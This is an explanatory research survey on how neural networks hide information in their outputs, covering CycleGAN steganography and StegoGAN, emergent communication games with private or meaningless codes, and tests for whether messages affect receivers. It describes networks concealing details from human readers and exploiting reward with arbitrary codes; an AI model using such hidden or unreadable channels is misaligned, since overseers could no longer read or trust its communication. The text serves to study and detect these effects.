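
Face editors change one attribute of a portrait, such as adding glasses, and should leave the rest alone. Gao, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing*, examined StarGAN, an editor that uses the same generator in both directions. If $T$ is the generator, $x$ the portrait and $\delta$ the requested change, the cycle penalty is

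$$\|T(T(x, \delta), -\delta) - x\|$$

so adding glasses and taking them off again should return the original. When StarGAN added glasses, the person's wrinkles and moles disappeared. When it removed them, nearly all the wrinkles and moles came back.

Gao and colleagues then gave the generator an edited portrait and requested a different change rather than a reversal of the first. It tended to restore the original portrait instead of making the requested change. The penalty may explain this, because during training the generator receives its own outputs only in the second half of the cycle, where the right answer is always the original. A hidden signal both marks a picture as one of these outputs and supplies the missing details, so the generator can reduce its loss by restoring the original, whatever attribute is requested. A user who adds a smile and then requests glasses may therefore get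 a portrait with neither.

Unlike the dots on the white roof, wrinkles belong in the output. An edited portrait can show every mole, so this is another case of a network hiding information it could have displayed. Gao and colleagues make the information easier to display by splitting the generator's internal features into smooth content and fine detail, and sending the fine detail straight from the early layers to the late ones. An additional discriminator checks whether the output has realistic fine detail.

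To measure what was still hidden, the researchers ran an image through the generator with no change requested, ran the result through again in the same way, and calculated the average difference between the two outputs. A large difference suggests that the second pass recovered details that the first had hidden. The full system scored 0.021, compared with 0.049 without the direct route for detail and 0.057 without the extra discriminator. When the direct route also carried smooth content, the score was 0.068, worse than with no direct route at all.

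### Whether the code only moves

Noise does not have to end the hiding. A generator could repeat each part of its message across many pixels, and the second generator could average the noise away. Shannon's formula for a noisy channel gives a limit on how much would get through. If a hidden signal and the added noise both follow a bell curve, with typical sizes $s$ and $n$, each colour value can carry at most

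$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{s^2}{n^2}\right) \text{ bits}$$

A signal of three levels under noise of eight levels can carry up to about 0.095 bits per value. A map has 196,608 values, so it could hold roughly 18,700 bits, compared with the earlier estimate of 312,000 for an undisturbed map. A trained network would probably fall far short of this limit, but the noise does not make hiding impossible.

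Gao and colleagues found that some disturbances hardly reduced the hiding. Between the two passes, they flipped the edited portrait (score 0.078), shifted its colours (0.059), or rotated and rescaled it (0.071), and made the same kind of change to the target. The network still hid detail, because none of these changes destroys a fine pattern. Judging from the pictures, the researchers concluded that random noise did reduce the hiding but also removed detail. Noise nevertheless had the worst score, 0.122, so the score must also reflect loss of image quality.

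A frozen denoiser can also fail to remove the code. When Utz and colleagues used one, some nuclei that were invisible in the generated image still reappeared in the recovered mask. They saw no such nuclei with the frequency filter. Comparing what a person sees with what the decoder recovers would reveal a code at any frequency, so this result suggests that the network did not simply move the code to other frequencies, at least in the examples they examined.

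A network can also carry information in visible labels that are wrong. Bashkirova and colleagues gave a game frame containing a white and green truck to a network trained with the guess discriminator. It labelled the green part as vegetation and the white part as building, and the second generator rebuilt something roughly like the truck from those labels. The researchers attributed the error to a lack of such trucks in the training data. Whatever the cause, the false labels encoded the truck's colours, and neither noise nor rounding would remove them.

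### Invented place names and tumours

Spurious details do little harm in a picture of a zebra, but an invented town on a map can mislead anyone who uses it, and an invented tumour in a brain scan could send a healthy patient for treatment. These errors are dangerous because they look right, so a reader who sees only the output cannot spot them.

Real maps have place names printed on them, and aerial photographs do not. A discriminator trained on real maps therefore gives a map without names a poor score, so the generator learns to invent names when it turns a photograph into a map. In the other direction, the map contains names that a realistic photograph would not show. CycleGAN can turn a map into an ordinary-looking aerial photograph and then restore the correct town names from it, which is possible only if the photograph contains them in hidden form.

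*StegoGAN* uses this second effect to stop the first. Since the network has to hide whatever has no counterpart in the other domain, the hidden material shows what the generator should not invent. The system works as follows:

1. The map-to-photograph generator turns a map into internal features, and a small added network gives each feature a score between 0 and 1 for how far it lacks a counterpart in photographs. These scores form a mask.
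2. The generator makes the photograph only from features that do have a counterpart. Faint noise then destroys any code in the photograph.
3. To rebuild the map, the other generator receives the noisy photograph along with the features that the mask held back, such as the place names.
4. When that generator translates a real photograph during training, it again receives held-back features from some map. It can satisfy the discriminator with those names and has no need to make up its own.
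5. In normal use, it receives only the photograph and produces a map without names.

In the medical test, the networks trained on 800 healthy brain scans of one type and 800 scans of another type, 60 per cent of which showed tumours. They then translated scans of healthy brains, so any tumour in the output was false. A tumour detector flagged 21.9 pixels in every 10,000 in CycleGAN's output and 1.1 in StegoGAN's. On French maps with place names, StegoGAN got 66 per cent of pixels almost exactly right, compared with 15 per cent for CycleGAN.

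A further experiment varied a penalty that discourages the network from holding features back. The training photographs contained no highways, but some of the training maps did. With the penalty at 0.3, *StegoGAN* produced no false highways. At 0.6, the network largely stopped using the separate route, and false highways covered 19 pixels in every 10,000. Their return is good evidence that the separate route had prevented them. When the penalty was very low, the network held back too much and the maps lost detail.

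The mask only roughly identifies features that lack a counterpart. On the French maps, it covered 81 per cent of the place-name pixels, but only 26 per cent of the area it marked was text. It also marked rivers and highways, whose appearance in photographs varies. *StegoGAN* acknowledges that what counts as lacking a counterpart is subjective, since any two collections of pictures differ when examined closely enough. On summer and winter landscapes, the method also removed snow that would have made the pictures more convincing. It suits maps and medical scans, where accuracy matters more than appearance.

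### Weakening or replacing the cycle loss

Because the cycle penalty encourages networks to hide information, designers could reduce it. Bashkirova and colleagues tried this on the game frames with no other repair, lowering the weights from 10 and 10 to 5 and 3, and report that the translations became unreliable. When Zhu and colleagues had earlier removed the penalty altogether, their network gave every photograph the same label map. Designers could instead drop only the requirement that a photograph be recovered from its map, which is impossible to meet without hiding information. But the remaining requirement, that a map be recovered from a generated photograph, can also lead to hiding, as the nuclei show.

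Another approach replaces the cycle with a contrastive loss, which rewards each patch of the output for matching the corresponding patch of the input better than it matches other patches. CUT, which uses this loss, has no second generator that could learn to read a code. In the *StegoGAN* comparison, CUT still produced false tumours in 17 pixels out of every 10,000, not much better than CycleGAN's 21.9. Removing the second generator deals with hidden content but not with invented content, which is a separate fault.

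Gao and colleagues considered a different substitute, which requires the editor to return the portrait unchanged when the user asks for no change. They report that STGAN, an editor trained this way, kept the wrinkles but often failed to make the requested edit. The contrast is smaller in their measurements than in their pictures. STGAN made the requested change in 83.2 per cent of cases, compared with 83.6 per cent for RelGAN, which uses a cycle penalty.

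Many newer image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. *StegoGAN*, published in 2024, notes that its method could extend to diffusion models trained with a cycle penalty, but leaves testing this to future work. The penalty trains a translator to recover each original from its own output, so it would put the same pressure on a diffusion model to hide information, regardless of how the model generates images. A diffusion model trained without that requirement would not be under this pressure.

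## Picture-naming games in which the names do not refer to what is pictured

In a referential game, the decoder uses the encoder's message to pick the right item from several. This is easier than the task of CycleGAN's second generator, which has to rebuild a whole photograph from a map. The philosopher David Lewis analysed such games in 1969, and researchers now train neural networks to play them to see what kind of language emerges. Nobody gives the messages a meaning in advance, so researchers infer what a message means from the pictures that prompt it. That inference can be wrong even when the networks play almost perfectly.

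### Two pictures, one symbol

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, used photographs of 463 everyday concepts, such as cats, apples and cars. Each round of their game has four steps:

1. The program picks two concepts at random, takes a photograph of each and marks one photograph as the target.
2. The encoder, called the sender, receives both photographs with the target always first. It chooses one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100.
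3. The decoder, called the receiver, gets the symbol and the two photographs in random order, and picks one.
4. If it picks the target, both networks get a reward of 1. Otherwise both get 0.

Reinforcement learning trains both networks on this reward alone. A third network, already trained to recognise objects, converts each photograph into a list of numbers (4,096 in most of the experiments), which both networks receive instead of pixels. These numbers reflect what kind of object the photograph shows, so the sender starts with plenty of information about categories.

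After training, the receiver picked the target at least 99 per cent of the time. To find out what the symbols meant, Lazaridou and colleagues grouped the concepts by the symbol the sender used most often for each. They calculated purity, the share of concepts that belong to the most common category in their group, using 20 broad categories such as mammals and weapons. With 100 symbols available, the better of two sender designs used 38 and reached a purity of 41 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for symbols assigned at random. The other design used only two symbols, which seemed to separate living things from non-living ones. Both results suggested that the symbols roughly named kinds of object.

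The game doesn't require names, though. The receiver has both photographs, so it needs only one bit of information to identify the target, whereas specifying one of 463 equally likely concepts would take nearly nine. The sender can supply that bit by signalling whether the target's list of numbers has the higher or lower value at, say, the third position. In a pilot study reported in *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning*, Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni (2016) had found a code of this kind by inspecting the weights of a sender with two symbols. They called it "cheating", in quotation marks, but acknowledged that it is the most efficient strategy when only two symbols are available.

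To encourage conceptual meanings, Lazaridou and colleagues changed the game so that the sender and receiver got different photographs of the same two concepts. If the target was a dog, the sender might get a photograph of a Chihuahua and the receiver one of a Boston terrier. They drew on game theory, in which players can coordinate only on facts that are common knowledge between them. The receiver never gets the sender's photograph and can't use details specific to it, so the networks should have to rely on what dogs have in common.

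Purity rose from 41 to 45 per cent for the sender described above, but the purity expected by chance rose more, from 18 to 24 per cent, so the margin over chance fell slightly. With a vocabulary of 10 symbols, the margin grew from 17 to 19 points. Even when the two networks get different photographs, they can still succeed on most pairs by comparing a single number, for example if dogs usually have a higher value than cars at the third position.

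### Networks that agree with each other but not with the input

In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) rebuilt both games using the better sender and the same 463 concepts and 100 symbols, and trained the networks from 100 random starts. They examined the networks' internal representations as well as the symbols. Each network converts a photograph's 4,096 numbers into a shorter list, and comparing these lists shows which photographs the network treats as alike.

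The lists can't be compared number by number, because the seventh number in the sender's list need not correspond to the seventh in the receiver's. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, instead calculates how similar each network's lists are for every pair of photographs. It then measures how closely the two networks' rankings of the pairs agree. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

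An invented example with two dogs and a car shows how two networks can agree with each other while both depart from the input:

| Pair of photographs | Similarity in the input | In the sender | In the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two dogs | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| First dog and car | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Second dog and car | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The sender and receiver rank the three pairs identically, so their score against each other is 1. Each scores −0.5 against the input, where the two dogs are the most similar pair.

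The main test used 4,610 new photographs, which make more than ten million pairs. Bouchacourt and Baroni expected the sender, receiver and input to converge, since the input already separates the concepts well. In the game with identical photographs, 96 of the 100 starts led to successful communication, and in these the sender and receiver scored 0.98 with each other and 0.33 with the input. In the four failures, they scored 0.39 with each other, and both scored higher with the input than in the successful runs (0.58 for the sender and 0.42 for the receiver). Learning to communicate apparently moved the networks away from the similarities they started with.

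Photographs of the same concept were less alike inside the sender than in the input. Their average similarity fell from 1.94 to 0.57 standard deviations above that of a typical pair. This average would have risen if the networks had simply merged all dogs into a single representation, which would be harmless because the game never requires them to tell one dog from another. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input, −0.27 in the sender and −0.59 in the receiver. The similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 in the input to 0.94 in the sender and 0.95 in the receiver. These pairs were among those that changed most, so they are not typical.

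The game with different photographs was harder to learn, and only 19 of the 100 runs succeeded. In those 19 runs, the sender and receiver scored 0.90 with each other, and 0.40 and 0.37 respectively with the input. Photographs of the same concept again became less alike, though by less. Photographs from the same broad class, such as furniture, became slightly more alike, so the change to the game had some of its intended effect.

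### Random noise and swapped targets

If the symbols named objects, the networks should fail when the input shows no objects. Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced each photograph's list of numbers with random numbers drawn from a bell curve and had the networks play without further training. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which the receiver picked the target; guessing would give 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on identical photographs | Tested on different photographs | Tested on random noise |
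|---|---|---|---|
| Identical photographs | 100 | 72 | 95 |
| Different photographs | 98 | 83 | 87 |

Networks trained on different photographs did better on noise than on the game they had practised. The noise test is easier in one respect, because the task is possible only if both networks receive the same random lists, and they can then compare exact numbers again. The figures come from the best training run in each game, so they don't show how often training produced a code that worked on noise.

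In a further test, Bouchacourt and Baroni gave the sender 1,000 pairs of noise lists, first with one list as the target and then with the other. The sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99 per cent of pairs. They took this to suggest that a symbol marks the result of comparing the two inputs rather than a stable property of one of them.

This is weaker evidence than the noise result, because a sender that named objects would also change its symbol when the target switched from a dog to a car. Even on noise, a sender that gave each list a fixed symbol, spread evenly over 100 symbols and regardless of the other list, would change its symbol in 99 per cent of swaps. A more direct test would keep the target and replace the other item, which would often change the symbol if the sender were comparing the two items but not if it were naming the target.

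In the pilot study, Lazaridou and colleagues also checked whether the sender used symbols consistently. They counted a symbol as inconsistent if the sender used it both when a picture was the target and when the same picture was the alternative. Both symbols were inconsistent in a vocabulary of two, compared with at most 5 per cent in a vocabulary of 100, although a larger vocabulary also gives each symbol fewer chances to be inconsistent. They added that an inconsistent symbol can still have a meaning people would recognise. For example, "the smiling one" could refer to the Mona Lisa when she is beside a frowning face, but to the other picture when she is beside someone with a broad grin.

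### How much the noise result proves

The random numbers in this test replaced the object-recognition network's output, not the pixels. One position in that output might respond strongly to fur. A sender that compares the two photographs at this position is signalling which is furrier. That signal has some conceptual content, but the same comparison would also work on random numbers. Success on noise therefore shows that the networks can communicate without concepts, but not that they do so with photographs. The avocados and the overall fall in similarity within concepts are better evidence of that, because they come from photographs.

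Lazaridou and Baroni, two of the researchers behind the original game, describe the evidence for human-like words in it as "mixed" in their survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020). They think the symbols probably compare shallow visual properties, and suggest that two symbols could convey average pixel brightness, for example. The brightness example goes beyond the experiment, since the networks never had access to pixels. More generally, they argue that training yields a code good enough for the task, and that expecting anything more of it is "wishful thinking".

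In a later experiment, reported in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021) trained networks directly on the pixels of 1.3 million photographs, without an object-recognition network to process them first. The sender sent one of 2,048 symbols, and the receiver used it to pick the target from 128 pictures, so guessing would succeed 0.8 per cent of the time. When the two networks shared the part that processes images, they succeeded on 93 per cent of new photographs and 85 per cent of pictures made of random pixels. When each had its own, they succeeded on 91 per cent of the photographs and 43 per cent of the random pictures.

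The shared version's symbols had no significant relation to what the photographs showed. The separate version's symbols followed object categories to some extent, even though that version succeeded on noise at more than fifty times the rate expected from guessing.

### Small changes to the rules

The rules of the game also affect what the messages convey. In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018) generated simple scenes, each with one coloured shape somewhere on a floor. The sender received only the target picture and could send several symbols in a row. The researchers varied how many pictures the receiver had to choose from and whether the object appeared in the same place for both networks.

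| Game | Pictures to choose from | Object's location for the two networks | Distinct messages | Success on new pictures | What the messages conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | Same | 1,068 | 93.6% | Location |
| B | 2 | Same | 13 | 93.4% | Nothing identifiable |
| C | 2 | Different | 8 | 85.7% | Mainly colour |
| D, with balanced colours and shapes | 2 | Different | 5 | 89.9% | Colour |

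In game A, the start of a message gave the object's horizontal position and the end gave its vertical position. Reducing the choice to two pictures left the success rate almost unchanged but produced messages that nobody could interpret. Moving the object between the two views made location useless, and the messages then mostly described colour.

The success rate in game D is what a code for colour alone would give. With five equally common colours, the other picture has the same colour as the target about one time in five. The receiver then has to guess and is right half the time, so its overall success rate is 90 per cent. Adding the shape would have resolved most of these ties, but training did not produce a code that included it. The sender's internal representation still contained much that its messages left out, including the object's position, which a simple classifier could read from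 the representation with 89 per cent accuracy.

Lazaridou and colleagues concluded that the messages are ad hoc conventions fitted to one game. They compared the messages to the private names people invent when they repeatedly describe abstract shapes to each other. Some of their training runs never reached successful communication, so the codes in the table can emerge under each set of rules but are not guaranteed to.

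### Attempts to make the symbols conceptual

One way to get meaningful symbols is to teach the sender words people already use. In the original study, Lazaridou and colleagues trained the sender half the time to name objects in photographs, using 100 labels supplied by people, and half the time to play the game. Purity rose to 70 per cent. When the target had one of the taught labels, the sender chose the right one 47 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent by chance. Human volunteers then played as the receiver with a separate set of pictures, few of which showed anything the sender had a label for. They picked the target 68 per cent of the time. All ten who were given the word "dolphin" correctly chose a stretch of sea. This approach needs human labels, and the words can lose their ordinary meaning if training for reward continues.

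Dessì and colleagues found a method that needs no labels. They cropped, recoloured and blurred each photograph at random, separately for the sender and the receiver, which changed the exact pixel values but usually kept the object in the picture. Success fell to about 82 per cent on ordinary photographs and to 0.8 per cent on noise, the rate expected from guessing. Symbols now corresponded to groups such as birds on branches or dogs indoors. The match between symbols and object categories, scored from 0 to 1, rose from 0.50 to 0.58 in the version with separate image processing. Dessì and colleagues caution that failing on noise isn't enough to show that symbols mean something to people, so they also measured the match with categories.

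Mihai and Hare (2021), in *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, tested similar changes on small pictures from ten classes, with 128 to choose from. They were concerned about hashing, in which the sender computes from the pixels a short code that identifies a picture without describing it. To detect it, they counted how many of the receiver's top five choices belonged to the target's class. Perfect hashing would give about 1, and messages that fully conveyed the class would give 5. Networks that learned to process images from scratch scored 1.50. Adding random noise to the sender's pictures made almost no difference (1.51), but altering the pictures separately for each network raised the score to 2.00 and reduced success from 94 to 72 per cent. Having the sender also work out how far its picture had been rotated gave similar results, so even the improved scores were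 much closer to that of perfect hashing than to 5.

### Why arbitrary codes can win

Theory helps to explain why these codes are so persistent. Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, call a code semantically consistent if two inputs that get the same message are, on average, more alike than two inputs picked at random:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|x_1-x_2\|^2 \,\big|\, S(x_1)=S(x_2)\big] < \mathbb{E}\big[\|x_1-x_2\|^2\big]$$

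Here $S(x)$ is the message for input $x$, and the double bars denote the distance between two inputs. They prove that a code can be optimal for a referential game without meeting this condition. Suppose a sender randomly assigns all possible pictures to 100 symbols in equal numbers, and the receiver knows the assignment. A randomly chosen alternative shares the target's symbol 1 per cent of the time, so the receiver picks the target in 99.5 per cent of rounds with two pictures. Sorting the pictures by subject into 100 equal groups would give the same accuracy.

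The proof assumes that the receiver can follow any rule, including a memorised list. Real networks have to handle new pictures, which a list wouldn't cover, but a hash computed from the pixels would still work.

The result is different when the receiver has to reconstruct the input. Its best guess for a given message is the average of all the inputs that produce it, so the loss is lowest when those inputs are close together. Ben Zion and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that every optimal code for this task is semantically consistent. People may still be unable to read such a code, because closeness is measured by numerical distance, which may not match a person's idea of similarity. A code that gives every input its own message is also automatically consistent, so a CycleGAN map that encodes every detail of its photograph would qualify, though nobody could read the details in it.

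### Searching for meaning automatically

Researchers still need ways to find out what a learned code means. Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, group messages by a labelled attribute of the picture, such as its shape or colour. Their program finds positions where every message in a group has the same symbol, then discards those where all messages across the groups share that symbol. The remaining positions give candidate rules linking symbols to attributes.

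The first test used drawings of two shapes. With one way of processing the images, seven of the ten positions in each message never changed. The other three conveyed facts such as whether both shapes were filled in, but not how the shapes were arranged. The receivers picked the target only 24 to 36 per cent of the time, depending on how the images were processed.

On real photographs of people, animals and round objects, the networks succeeded about 95 per cent of the time, but differences between messages were almost unrelated to labelled differences between photographs. The program found 12 to 25 rules per sender. For one sender, each rule linked a long string of symbols to a single attribute, such as skateboarding, and no smaller parts of the strings recurred with a stable meaning. Vanderplaetse and colleagues acknowledge that the method works poorly on codes like this. It also depends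 on attributes that people have labelled, so it could miss a code based on brightness or a hash. Many researchers have therefore used short lists of known attributes instead of photographs, because degenerate codes are easier to detect there, as Dessì and colleagues point out.

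## Question-and-answer games with private codes and empty messages

*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) used lists of known attributes instead of photographs. Its game has 64 objects, each with one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four styles, such as filled or dotted. Two networks exchange symbols about an object, and the transcript looks like a dialogue in which one asks about the object's attributes and the other answers. In two of the game's three versions, the answers did not name attributes.

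*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes games in which an observer could predict a network's next action from its message, but the message had almost no effect on the network that received it.

### Two questions about an unseen object

Each round of Kottur and colleagues' game has four steps:

1. The answerer receives an object, such as a green dotted square. The questioner receives a task, which is two attributes in a set order, such as colour and style. Neither network gets the other's information.
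2. The questioner sends one symbol and the answerer sends one back.
3. They exchange one more symbol each.
4. The questioner guesses the two values. Both networks get a reward of 1 if both values are right and −10 otherwise.

The answerer is therefore the encoder and the questioner is the decoder, although the questioner also sends messages. A person would expect the code to have one question symbol for each attribute and one answer symbol for each value.

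Kottur and colleagues trained the networks on 80 per cent of the objects and tested them on the rest. They varied the number of symbols and whether the answerer remembered the first exchange during the second.

| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer has memory | Both values right, training objects | Both values right, new objects | At least one right, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
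| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% | 94.9% |

Random guesses would get both values right 6 per cent of the time and at least one right 44 per cent. The test had only 78 questions, with six tasks for each of about 13 objects (a fifth of the 64), so 25.6 per cent is 20 correct guesses.

### Answers that name the whole object

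With 64 answer symbols, the answerer could identify every object with a single symbol, and two symbols gave it 4,096 combinations. It learned to send a pair of symbols that identified the whole object, mostly regardless of the question, and the questioner learned to look up the two values it needed.

Kottur and colleagues recorded both the pair 14, 31 and the pair 40, 1 for a red filled triangle. The other two pairs in the middle column below are invented to show how such a codebook works. The last column uses the code the networks learned in the third version of the game.

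| Object | Answers in a whole-object code | Answers about shape, then colour, in the third version |
|---|---|---|
| Red filled triangle | 14, 31 or 40, 1 | 1, 4 |
| Red filled square | 7, 52 | 2, 4 |
| Blue filled triangle | 22, 14 | 1, 1 |

The second row rules out reading 14 as "triangle" and 31 as "red", which the first dialogue alone would allow, because a red square gets neither symbol. In the last column, the answer is 4 for both red objects when the question is about colour, and 1 for both triangles when the question is about shape. The symbol 1 can also mean "blue", depending on the question.

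Asking different questions about the same object is a direct way to tell the two codes apart. An answer that encodes an attribute should change with the question, while one that encodes the whole object can stay the same.

Kottur and colleagues say the networks scored poorly on the test because the codebook has no entry for a new object. The networks still did better than chance on new objects, so the code was probably not a completely arbitrary list.

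### Twelve symbols for twelve values

The second version has three question symbols and twelve answer symbols, apparently just enough for one word per attribute and one per value. The questioner instead learned to send both attributes in the task with its first symbol: X for shape and style, Y for colour and shape, and Z for colour and style. It did not need to send their order, because it could put the values in order itself at the end. Its second symbol followed no consistent pattern.

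Once the answerer had received the task, it needed to identify one of only 16 pairs of values, while two answers from a vocabulary of twelve symbols allow 144 combinations. It assigned combinations of answers to pairs of values, so the second answer had no meaning without the first. The same symbol also meant different things in the first and second exchanges.

Kottur and colleagues say this code fails on new objects because it has no separate parts to recombine, but that can't be the full explanation. Each of the 16 colour and shape pairs occurs in four styles, so removing 13 objects from training can eliminate at most three pairs. A code that depended only on the two requested values would therefore have covered most of the test. The score of 38.5 per cent suggests that the answers also varied with the unrequested attribute.

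### Why less memory and fewer symbols gave readable words

In the third version, Kottur and colleagues cut the answer vocabulary to four and reset the answerer's memory after each exchange. The networks now used Y to ask about shape, X about colour and Z about style, and each answer named one value.

Counting the possible messages shows why. Two answers from a vocabulary of four give 16 combinations, exactly the number of value pairs in a task. If the answers to a colour and shape task also depended on style, too few combinations would be left to separate all 16 pairs. Without memory, the answerer must also give the same answer to X whichever task the questioner has. If the questioner uses X for both the colour and shape task and the colour and style task, the answer can depend only on colour, because that is the only attribute the two tasks share.

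This argument assumes perfect play on all 64 objects and a fixed pair of questions for each task. It also suggests that neither limit, the four-symbol vocabulary or the lack of memory, would have been enough alone. An answerer with four symbols and a memory could learn the task from the first question and assign the 16 combinations arbitrarily. An answerer with twelve symbols but no memory could mix some of the shape into its answer about colour. Kottur and colleagues changed both limits at once, so their experiment does not test this.

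Even the readable code failed on about a quarter of the test questions. The questioner usually asked for the right attributes, but the answerer gave a wrong value, such as the wrong colour. Kottur and colleagues suggest that the answerer's network had not learned to process unfamiliar combinations accurately.

### Messages that predict an action but do not affect one

Lowe and colleagues distinguish two requirements for communication. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages are statistically related to what it observes or does. Positive listening means that some message changes the receiver's behaviour, compared with a blank one. They found that positive signalling can develop without positive listening.

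In the game, two networks each choose an action, and a table gives both rewards for every combination of actions. The networks' interests may partly conflict. Both receive the full table, and each sends one symbol, without penalty, before they act. When the table stayed the same in every round, no communication developed. When the program generated a new random table each round, the messages began to predict the sender's next action.

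Lowe and colleagues measured this with speaker consistency, the information that a message $m$ gives about its sender's action $a$:

$$\sum_{a,m} p(a,m)\,\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

A score of 0 means the message gives no information about the action. The scores use natural logarithms, so 0.69 equals one bit. They then changed the training to find out where the relationship came from.

| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
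|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Receiver gets random symbols instead of the messages | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| No training of the message output | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

In the second row, the other network received random symbols instead of the real messages, so the messages could not have helped it. They still predicted the sender's action as well as before. Rewards also hardly changed. With two actions, they averaged 1.42 with random symbols and 1.43 with real messages.

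The relationship came from the design of the networks. Each network processed the payoff table through shared layers, followed by two small output layers, one for the action and one for the message. To choose good actions, the network had to separate tables that required different actions in its shared layers. The messages would partly reflect this separation even if the weights of the message output were random. Using separate networks for messages and actions almost eliminated the relationship.

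The messages were redundant with the payoff tables. When Lowe and colleagues trained small networks to predict the other player's action, the networks did about as well with the tables alone as with the tables and the message.

### Changing the message and watching the receiver

Lowe and colleagues proposed measuring listening directly with a metric called the causal influence of communication. They hold the game fixed, give the receiver each possible message in turn and calculate how its action probabilities change. If the receiver chooses the first action 70 per cent of the time whatever the message, the message has no influence. If it chooses that action 90 per cent of the time after message A and 10 per cent after message B, and the two messages are equally common, the influence is about half a bit.

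They calculate the influence within each game before averaging. Suppose one network truthfully announces its action and the other always makes the best reply. Across many random payoff tables, the best reply to any given announcement is the first action about half the time, so the announcements and replies would look unrelated if the games were pooled.

In games with two actions, 89.3 per cent had an influence score within 2 per cent of the score for messages that have no effect. With eight actions, 99.9 per cent did.

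Cutting the channel after training is a less reliable test. Networks can fail on unfamiliar input, so setting every message to zero can lower performance even if the messages contained nothing useful. Lowe and colleagues recommend training a comparison pair without a channel, or changing messages as in the causal test. Their definition of listening also excludes a receiver that processes a message without changing its behaviour. The 2024 survey *Emergent Language* counts that as listening too, which makes listening harder to detect from behaviour.

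Lowe and colleagues expect empty messages mainly where messages and actions share layers and the receiver has another source of information. Kottur's questioner has no other source, so its success shows that the answers affected it. But in the version with 64 symbols, the questions had little effect on the answers. A single transcript can therefore contain answers in a private code alongside nearly empty questions.

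An observer can also look for information in the wrong place. Lazaridou and Baroni describe games in which networks conveyed information through the number of turns they took, regardless of which symbols they sent.

### Whether an unexplained code is hidden

Nobody told Kottur's networks to use English, and their symbols have no ordinary meaning that the code could contradict. Kottur and colleagues call the whole-object strategy "cheating", in their own quotation marks, but it followed the rules and earned the full reward. The misleading parts are the description of the exchange as questions and answers and the vocabulary that seems to match the list of attributes.

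By the definition based on usable information, the code still hides something from a person who reads a transcript without the codebook, but so does any foreign language. A more useful test is whether a newcomer can learn the code from examples. Capone (2026) tried this with a different game in *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*. One network, the speaker, receives examples of a rule for transforming a coloured grid and sends eight symbols to another network, the executor. The executor receives only the symbols and a new grid, and must apply the rule.

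When Capone gave the executor a message from a different round, the share of correct grid cells fell from 81 to 36 per cent, so the executor was using the messages. He then froze a speaker trained on reward and trained a new executor on its messages. The new executor solved 11 to 12 per cent of unfamiliar three-step rules, compared with 15.8 per cent for the original executors and 0.4 per cent when Capone shuffled the messages. He calls the code "public", which is true for a learner that gets thousands of messages with the correct results, but a person reading a few transcripts does not have that data.

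In Lowe's games, an observer can learn more from a message than the receiver does, whereas the decoder usually learns more than a human reader. An observer who has records of past games but no payoff table can learn something about the sender's next action from its message. The receiver already has the table, so it learns almost nothing from the message. The message hides nothing from the observer, who could still wrongly assume that it matters to the receiver.

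### When codes develop separate parts

Later experiments only partly support the idea that tight limits produce structured codes. In *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2019) expected structure to appear within a certain range of network and channel sizes. They found evidence for a lower limit but none for an upper one.

In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a language model play a naming game with eight objects. The models' weights were fixed, so they could adapt only through the record of earlier rounds in their prompts. A channel with exactly eight messages proved fragile, although it should have been ideal by one theoretical argument, and larger channels generally worked better. Among the memory designs compared, a shared table of successful messages gave the highest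 accuracy, 83 per cent, but the models had built a lookup table in which similar objects did not get similar messages. The design with the least memory showed the most structure, as Kottur's result would suggest, but each design had only three runs, and the results varied widely.

Repeatedly introducing new learners has produced structured codes more often. In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, Kaszyński (2026) trained networks to report how bouncy and how slippery a ball was from video. He replaced the receivers with untrained ones every 40 passes through the data, which favours codes that are quick to learn. In 43 of 80 runs, one symbol came to represent mainly bounciness and the other mainly friction, compared with 20 per cent of runs without the replacements. With four senders, each covering part of the video, this happened in all 80 runs. Blanking one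 symbol position reduced accuracy on the matching property by about 15 percentage points and on others by less than 3. The unfamiliarity of blank symbols would not by itself explain such selective damage. On a task with distinct visual categories, the networks went back to memorising a code for each class.

Talebirad and colleagues describe a similar result from 2025, in which Kouwenhoven and colleagues passed a code from one language model to the next. The code began with a separate name for each object and gradually acquired reusable parts.

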